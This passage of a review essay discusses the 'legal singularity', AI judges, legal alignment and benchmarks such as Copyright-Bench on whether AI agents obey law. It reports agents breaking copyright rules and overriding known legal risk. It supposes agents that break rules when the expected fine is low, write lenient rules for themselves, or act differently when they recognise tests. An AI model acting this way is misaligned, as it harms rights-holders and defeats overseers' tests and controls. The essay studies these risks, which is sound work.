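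Markou goes further and concludes that a fully realised legal singularity would be "no longer law". This conclusion depends on Luhmann's account of what law is, and a person who has waited three years for a hearing may not care whether the replacement counts as law. Markou concedes that existing law is slow, expensive and unequal, and that someone could accept his description and still prefer the new system. His claim about discretion doesn't depend on Luhmann and is easier to test.

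### Robodebt

Markou lists Australia's Robodebt scheme among the cases in which courts and inquiries have encountered this problem. The government used it between 2015 and 2019 to look for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The scheme divided annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If this figure was higher than the person had reported, they had to disprove the difference or face a debt.

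A worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging the A$26,000 earned over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the claimant appears to have hidden A$13,000 and may receive a bill for benefits that were correctly paid. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

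When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The settlement provided a further A$112 million.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of machine learning. But it does support Markou's point about discretion. Officials had usually checked with employers before raising a debt, and a single decision about which data to use replaced hundreds of thousands of these checks.

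Aidid and Alarie could draw a different lesson from it. Averaging was unlawful, and the royal commission that reported in 2023 found that government lawyers had warned about it in 2014, before the scheme began. People with instant and reliable access to the law might have known that they owed nothing. Markou also argues that courts struggle to reach the design of such systems, but a court did so here, after the scheme had been running for about four years. In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato, and accepted that averaging alone could not establish her debt.

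### Experiments with AI judges

Much of this dispute concerns what a machine would do in a judge's place, and researchers have begun to test that. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The experimenters varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic.

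Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the defendant's character had a large one, though it was legally irrelevant. Judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked.

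GPT-4o did better than the judges if their sympathy was a bias, but worse if it was mercy, which Aidid says people still have to contribute to the law. The experiment can't show which it was, because it measured what influenced the decisions, not whether they were just. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but left out the defendant's character, so a model that learned only from the reasons judges give would miss something that strongly influenced their decisions.

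In *Silicon Formalism* (February 2026), Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a different case, which 61 federal judges had decided in an experiment by Spamann and Daniel Klerman. Participants had to decide which state's law should govern a claim about a car accident. Some had to apply a rule that selects the law of the place where the accident happened, and others a standard that selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

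The judges' 52% is about what tossing a coin would achieve, since there were two possible outcomes. With only 61 judges, the margin of error runs from roughly 39% to 65%, but even the top of that range is far below GPT-5's score. The result supports Alarie's prediction, which requires machines that can handle standards as well as rules. However, Posner and Saran could mark the answers only because this case had a correct one under the standard too. In the cases that Aidid and Alarie expect to leave to judges, competent lawyers disagree about the correct answer. GPT-5's perfect score also comes from a single car accident case, and repeating that case many times doesn't show how the model would decide other disputes.

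Jonathan Choi is much less impressed with the models. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (December 2025), he tested them on interpreting legal language and compared their answers with people's answers to a survey. The models' judgments changed considerably with the wording of the prompt, the method of extracting an answer and the choice of model. They were also unreliable evidence of what words ordinarily mean. Newer models may be more consistent, but as long as rewording a question can change the answer, the person who words it has some of the discretion that automation was supposed to remove.

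These experiments also show why agreement with judges is a poor measure of justice. Suppose judges decide 1,000 applications for relief, and their only mistakes are refusing 100 people who deserved it. A model that copies every decision agrees with the judges 100% of the time, while a model that decides every case justly agrees with them only 90% of the time.

Researchers can test for some kinds of unfairness without using judges as the benchmark, by changing a fact that should not matter and seeing whether the answer changes. GPT-4o passed such a test when it ignored the defendant's character. But a model that refused all 1,000 applications would also pass, and to tell that model from a just one, somebody has to decide which applicants deserved relief.

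## AI in legal institutions, and law as a means of aligning AI, 2025 to 2026

Alarie's more recent work, with the law professor Samuel Becher, would give communities a larger part in deciding what is just. In *LexOptima* (2025), they propose a legal system that uses "decentralized, community-driven data and algorithms" to produce law in real time and fit it to the circumstances. Communities would help create the norms, and software would turn them into specific rules. Becher and Alarie also mention a "need for robust human oversight", but this could mean anything from a power to veto a rule to an annual report on it.

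Calling a system community-driven leaves open who decides. If a city wants an eviction rule for a district where tenants outnumber landlords, a survey of residents would probably favour the tenants. Data from past court cases might favour the landlords, who bring most of the cases and can choose which ones to settle. Someone has to choose between the two sources before the software can produce a rule.

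Becher and Alarie's article *Legal Order in the Age of AI Agents* is about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, they think agents could spread legal knowledge and warn people of legal risks before harm occurs. They also describe "algorithmic constitutionalism", in which AI systems would themselves build in and enforce constitutional norms instead of leaving them to the courts. For example, a benefits system could be built so that it cannot stop a person's payments until they have received notice and a chance to reply. The norm would come from the constitution, but the system's designers would decide how many days' notice it gave. If courts kept their present powers, they could overrule the designers, but only after somebody sued.

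In *Superjustice*, Becher and Alarie (2026) propose what their publisher calls "hybrid human and AI justice". Communities would gain power through decentralised governance, law would adapt to each person's circumstances, and people and AI would make decisions together. The book's framework is called CRISPR-J, for cost-effective, rapid, inclusive, smart, predictive and resilient justice. A legal system could have all six qualities without letting anyone overrule the AI.

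Alarie discussed the book in an August 2026 interview for the American Enterprise Institute, *Data-Driven Decisions in the Courtroom (with Benjamin Alarie)*. Torres (2026) introduces the interview by asking who is accountable when an AI system contributes to a legal decision and makes a mistake. This is hard to answer for a hybrid system, because the community that supplied the norm, the engineers who encoded it and the official who signed the decision could blame one another. The right of appeal to a human, which Alarie has said he favours, would let the losing party get a mistake corrected but would not settle who pays for the damage.

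### Two alignment problems

Readers of the 2023 book find two different claims about alignment in it. Alschner cites a passage in which Aidid and Alarie write that law has its own alignment problem because it can fall out of step with society's needs and values, especially when society changes quickly. They want technology to help law keep up. Markou also takes them to claim that AI's alignment problem can be solved by "making law itself an instrument of alignment".

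Markou limits the second claim to "the legal domain", so it seems to cover only AI that does legal work, such as a program that classifies workers. Saying that law can align an AI that trades shares or writes software would be a further claim, and Aidid and Alarie's main argument doesn't depend on it. The University of Toronto Faculty of Law quotes them as predicting law that is "operationally vastly more knowable", which would benefit people whether or not it helped to align AI.

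Computation can detect some kinds of drift, such as a fine that inflation has made trivial. It can also measure the gap between law and public opinion, but someone still has to decide whether to close that gap. If 70% of people object to a ruling that protects an unpopular religion, the law may have drifted from society's values, or the constitution may be protecting a minority as intended.

### Law as a target for AI

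Other writers have argued in detail for aligning AI with law. AI companies write their own documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) object that the public has little say in these documents. *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (2025) similarly argues that AI should be aligned with democratically made law, because nobody has settled whose ethics it should follow.

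*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that AI systems should obey about as broad a set of existing laws as people must. For example, an agent told to win a contract would refuse to pay a bribe, even if the bribe would work and its user had asked for it. The law doesn't currently treat AI systems as legal actors, so the paper proposes imposing legal duties on agents directly. The Regulatory Review explains that these duties would not necessarily make agents legal persons. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect future agents to read laws in ordinary language, keep track of changes and ask for help in difficult cases, so developers would not have to translate every rule into code.

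Kolt and colleagues use the broader term legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They describe three ways of doing this:

- **Following the content of the law.** An agent that builds a website respects copyright, as a human designer would have to, whether or not copyright law formally applies to the agent.
- **Borrowing methods of interpretation.** A user asks an AI to unmask anonymous social media accounts, and its instructions say only "respect privacy". It works out what this requires by looking at similar past cases and at the purpose of the instruction.
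- **Borrowing legal structures.** An assistant that handles someone's money stays within the authority it has received, avoids conflicts of interest and asks when it is unsure. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, already makes similar demands of human agents.

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin compares law to an umpire when it punishes badly aligned AI and to a coach when it offers solutions to learn from. Those solutions can help even where no statute applies.

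Kolt and colleagues regard legal compliance as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI. Much harmful behaviour is legal, and strict obedience can also be harmful, as when a self-driving car keeps to the speed limit on the way to hospital. They say a well-aligned system must refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, but they are less sure about a tax law that exploits a group too weak to change it. To recognise unjust laws, an AI that can refuse them needs a standard besides national law. They suggest international human rights law, which would help in the extreme cases but also contains many disputed terms.

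Why an AI obeys the law also matters. In the essay that gave Alarie his 2016 title, Holmes wrote that to know the law, one should look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about material consequences. Suppose an AI agent can gain $2,000 by breaking a rule. The fine is $10,000, but the authorities catch only one offender in ten, so the expected fine is $1,000. An agent that cares only about consequences would break the rule, and Alarie's forecasting tools would make its calculation more accurate.

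In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt contrasts this with Hart's "internal point of view", in which people treat the law as a standard for judging their own and others' conduct. An agent with this view would comply even when nobody could catch it, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt doubts that anyone yet knows how to build such an agent. Testing for this view is also difficult, because AI agents often recognise tests and behave differently in them.

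### Whether AI agents obey the law now

Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, tested whether AI agents respect copyright when they are not asked a legal question. The agents had to choose an image for a company website, merchandise such as T-shirts, or a presentation to investors from a set of 200 photographs. Half came from the US National Park Service, which anyone may use, and half from a commercial picture library. The researchers paired photographs of similar content and quality, so an agent had to open a file stating their copyright status to tell which ones it was free to use.

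They tested 11 models available by December 2025, with 240 runs for each combination of task, instruction and setting, and compared them with 176 people who were given no legal training. The instructions either didn't mention copyright, included a request to respect intellectual property, imposed time pressure, or combined time pressure with a remark that licences didn't matter. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent or person chose a restricted photograph, averaged over the three tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall record of the 11 models and Llama-4-Scout the worst.

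| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama-4-Scout | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of copyright | 38% | 50% | 36% |
| Respect intellectual property | 11% | 25% | 2% |
| Hurry | 40% | 54% | 36% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 21% | 66% | 48% |

Half the photographs were restricted, so an agent choosing at random would pick a restricted one 50% of the time. Without a reminder about copyright, Llama-4-Scout did no better than that, and Claude Opus 4.5 did only somewhat better. People who weren't reminded did about as badly as Claude, but nearly all of those who were reminded complied. The human figures are rough because, if participants were split evenly, there were only about fifteen for each combination of task and instruction.

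The remark about licences made all seven proprietary models choose fewer restricted photographs than they did when copyright wasn't mentioned, but it made all four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, choose more. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may make the proprietary models more careful.

The agents rarely defied the law openly. The researchers read the records of 100 violations by three models, and in about 45 the agent had never opened the file with the copyright notice. In about 25 it had opened the file but misjudged the result, for instance assuming that the user already had the rights to anything in the project folder. The agent recognised the legal risk but put the user's wishes first in only about 10. An employee might well make the same assumption about the folder, and would often be right, so the test partly measures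 how carefully agents check. All the models came out before 2026, and newer ones may check more often.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on 600 ordinary requests that an agent could carry out legally or illegally under European Union law. The requests covered six areas, including data protection and discrimination. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally 55% of the time, and the worst 38%. Adding the text of the relevant laws to Gemini's instructions and telling it to comply made little difference. The result is uncertain because the researchers had to discard trials in which a model didn't use the necessary tool, and in the area most affected only about 30% of trials were usable.

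Both tests are relevant to Alarie's hope for more determinate law, which would help only agents that look up the rule. In Copyright-Bench the law was as clear as it could be, because each photograph's file stated its status. Yet the best model still chose a restricted photograph more than a third of the time when nobody mentioned copyright.

### When AI also writes the law

Greater legal certainty would help an agent that does check the law. Suppose a company's agent must give customers "reasonable notice" before raising a price. Today the agent has to estimate what a court would consider reasonable. Under the complete law that Aidid and Alarie imagine, it could look up the notice required for each customer, say 21 days. Its developer could also test whether it had given 21 days' notice, which is much easier than testing whether the notice was reasonable.

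But in complete law, another AI system may have produced the 21 days. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars travels at 120 kilometres an hour where the limit is 100. The fleet would get a perfect score on a compliance test if the cars slowed down or if the limit rose to 120. If the same AI system drives the cars and sets the limit, the score no longer shows that anyone has brought the cars under control.

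Kolt describes an AI agent that writes lenient rules for cryptocurrencies so that it can trade more freely. AI has already helped to write rules. A city government in Brazil used it to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has said it plans to do so nationally. Anthropic lists "several Claude models" as co-authors of Claude's constitution and says they wrote first drafts of some of its text. The models therefore helped to write rules for their own behaviour, but humans invited them to, so this is not evidence of scheming.

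The problem can arise without bad intentions because, as Kolt points out, developers will probably build most legal agents on a handful of underlying models. Suppose one of these models interprets "vehicle" to exclude delivery robots. The agent that drafts a traffic law, the robot that has to obey it and the assistant that advises the judge could all make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation that the interpretation was correct.

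People also write the laws they live under, which most regard as a strength of democracy, but they do so to govern themselves. Law used to align AI is meant to make it follow human intentions and values. Kolt and colleagues add that AI systems have no legitimate authority to write their own law, and compare the danger to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it.

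Some circularity would remain even if people wrote every statute. A law-following agent has to interpret a law to obey it, so when the wording is vague, the agent partly decides for itself what the law requires. Today an independent court can correct it. The legal singularity would make the law less vague, but it would also give machines much of the interpreting that courts now do to correct such errors.

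### Perfect enforcement and coevolution

AI could also remove the gap between what the law says and what the authorities enforce. Kolt expects agents working at superhuman speed and scale to make "perfect enforcement" possible, with a penalty for even the smallest offence. This would deter the agent that stood to gain $2,000, since it would face the full $10,000 fine. But if lawmakers had set the fine knowing that only one offender in ten would pay it, everyone else would face an expected penalty ten times what lawmakers intended.

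Kolt is more worried about what would happen to protest. Civil disobedience has helped change unjust laws, and under perfect enforcement the authorities could punish people before their challenge reached a court. Whoever controlled the agents would also have unprecedented power over which laws to enforce and against whom. Agents that obeyed every law could also hinder civil disobedience without any police involvement, because nobody could get their help in breaking an unjust law.

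In the longer run, Kolt expects law and AI to shape each other, a process he calls coevolution. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI agents some private rights, such as the right to make contracts, so that they have more to gain from cooperating with people than from fighting them. Kolt replies that legal recognition helped corporations become powerful enough to shape the law for their own ends, and that AI agents could do the same. He quotes a warning by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that people could lose the ability to take part in a legal system they no longer understand.

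### Keeping the target independent

The most direct remedy that Kolt and colleagues mention is to limit what AI may do in lawmaking and keep the important decisions with people. This gets harder as the number of rules increases. If an AI system issued 50,000 microdirectives a day, ten reviewers spending five minutes on each could check only about a thousand in an eight-hour day, so most bad rules would go unreviewed even though the reviewers were able to reject them.

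Other AI systems could do some of the checking, and Kolt discusses using advanced agents to test whether other agents obey the law. Markou's demand for review by a different system under a different institution would be a useful condition. The two systems would need different underlying models too, since two institutions could easily buy the same one without realising it. Markou also proposes that a machine's output should prompt officials to give reasons instead of replacing them. A judge who used a risk score in sentencing would have to explain how much weight they gave it and why other descriptions of the case were less convincing.

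Kolt also wants governments to require documents such as Claude's constitution to include a more explicit instruction to obey the law. Anthropic's January 2026 version did not include legal compliance among its "hard constraints", the few rules Claude must never break. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that in principle every AI constitution could be required to open with a common section that overrides the rest, and Kolt suggests that law could be that section. Doing so would not remove the circularity if AI had written the law.

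Kolt and colleagues would add outside testing before and after release, certification for risky uses, and public reports when an AI system breaks the law. They also insist that designing an AI to follow the law does not free its developer or user from responsibility. This partly answers the question of accountability, because an injured person could still sue someone even if a machine had both written and followed the rule.

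People could also keep control of the goals while machines wrote the detailed rules, which is close to the division of labour that Aidid and Alarie take from Casey and Niblett. This would work best where people can measure success without relying on the AI's interpretation. For example, if a legislature wants fewer road deaths and a machine sets the speed limits, anyone can count the deaths. A goal of fewer inequitable tax bills would be harder to measure, because people would first have to agree on which bills are inequitable.
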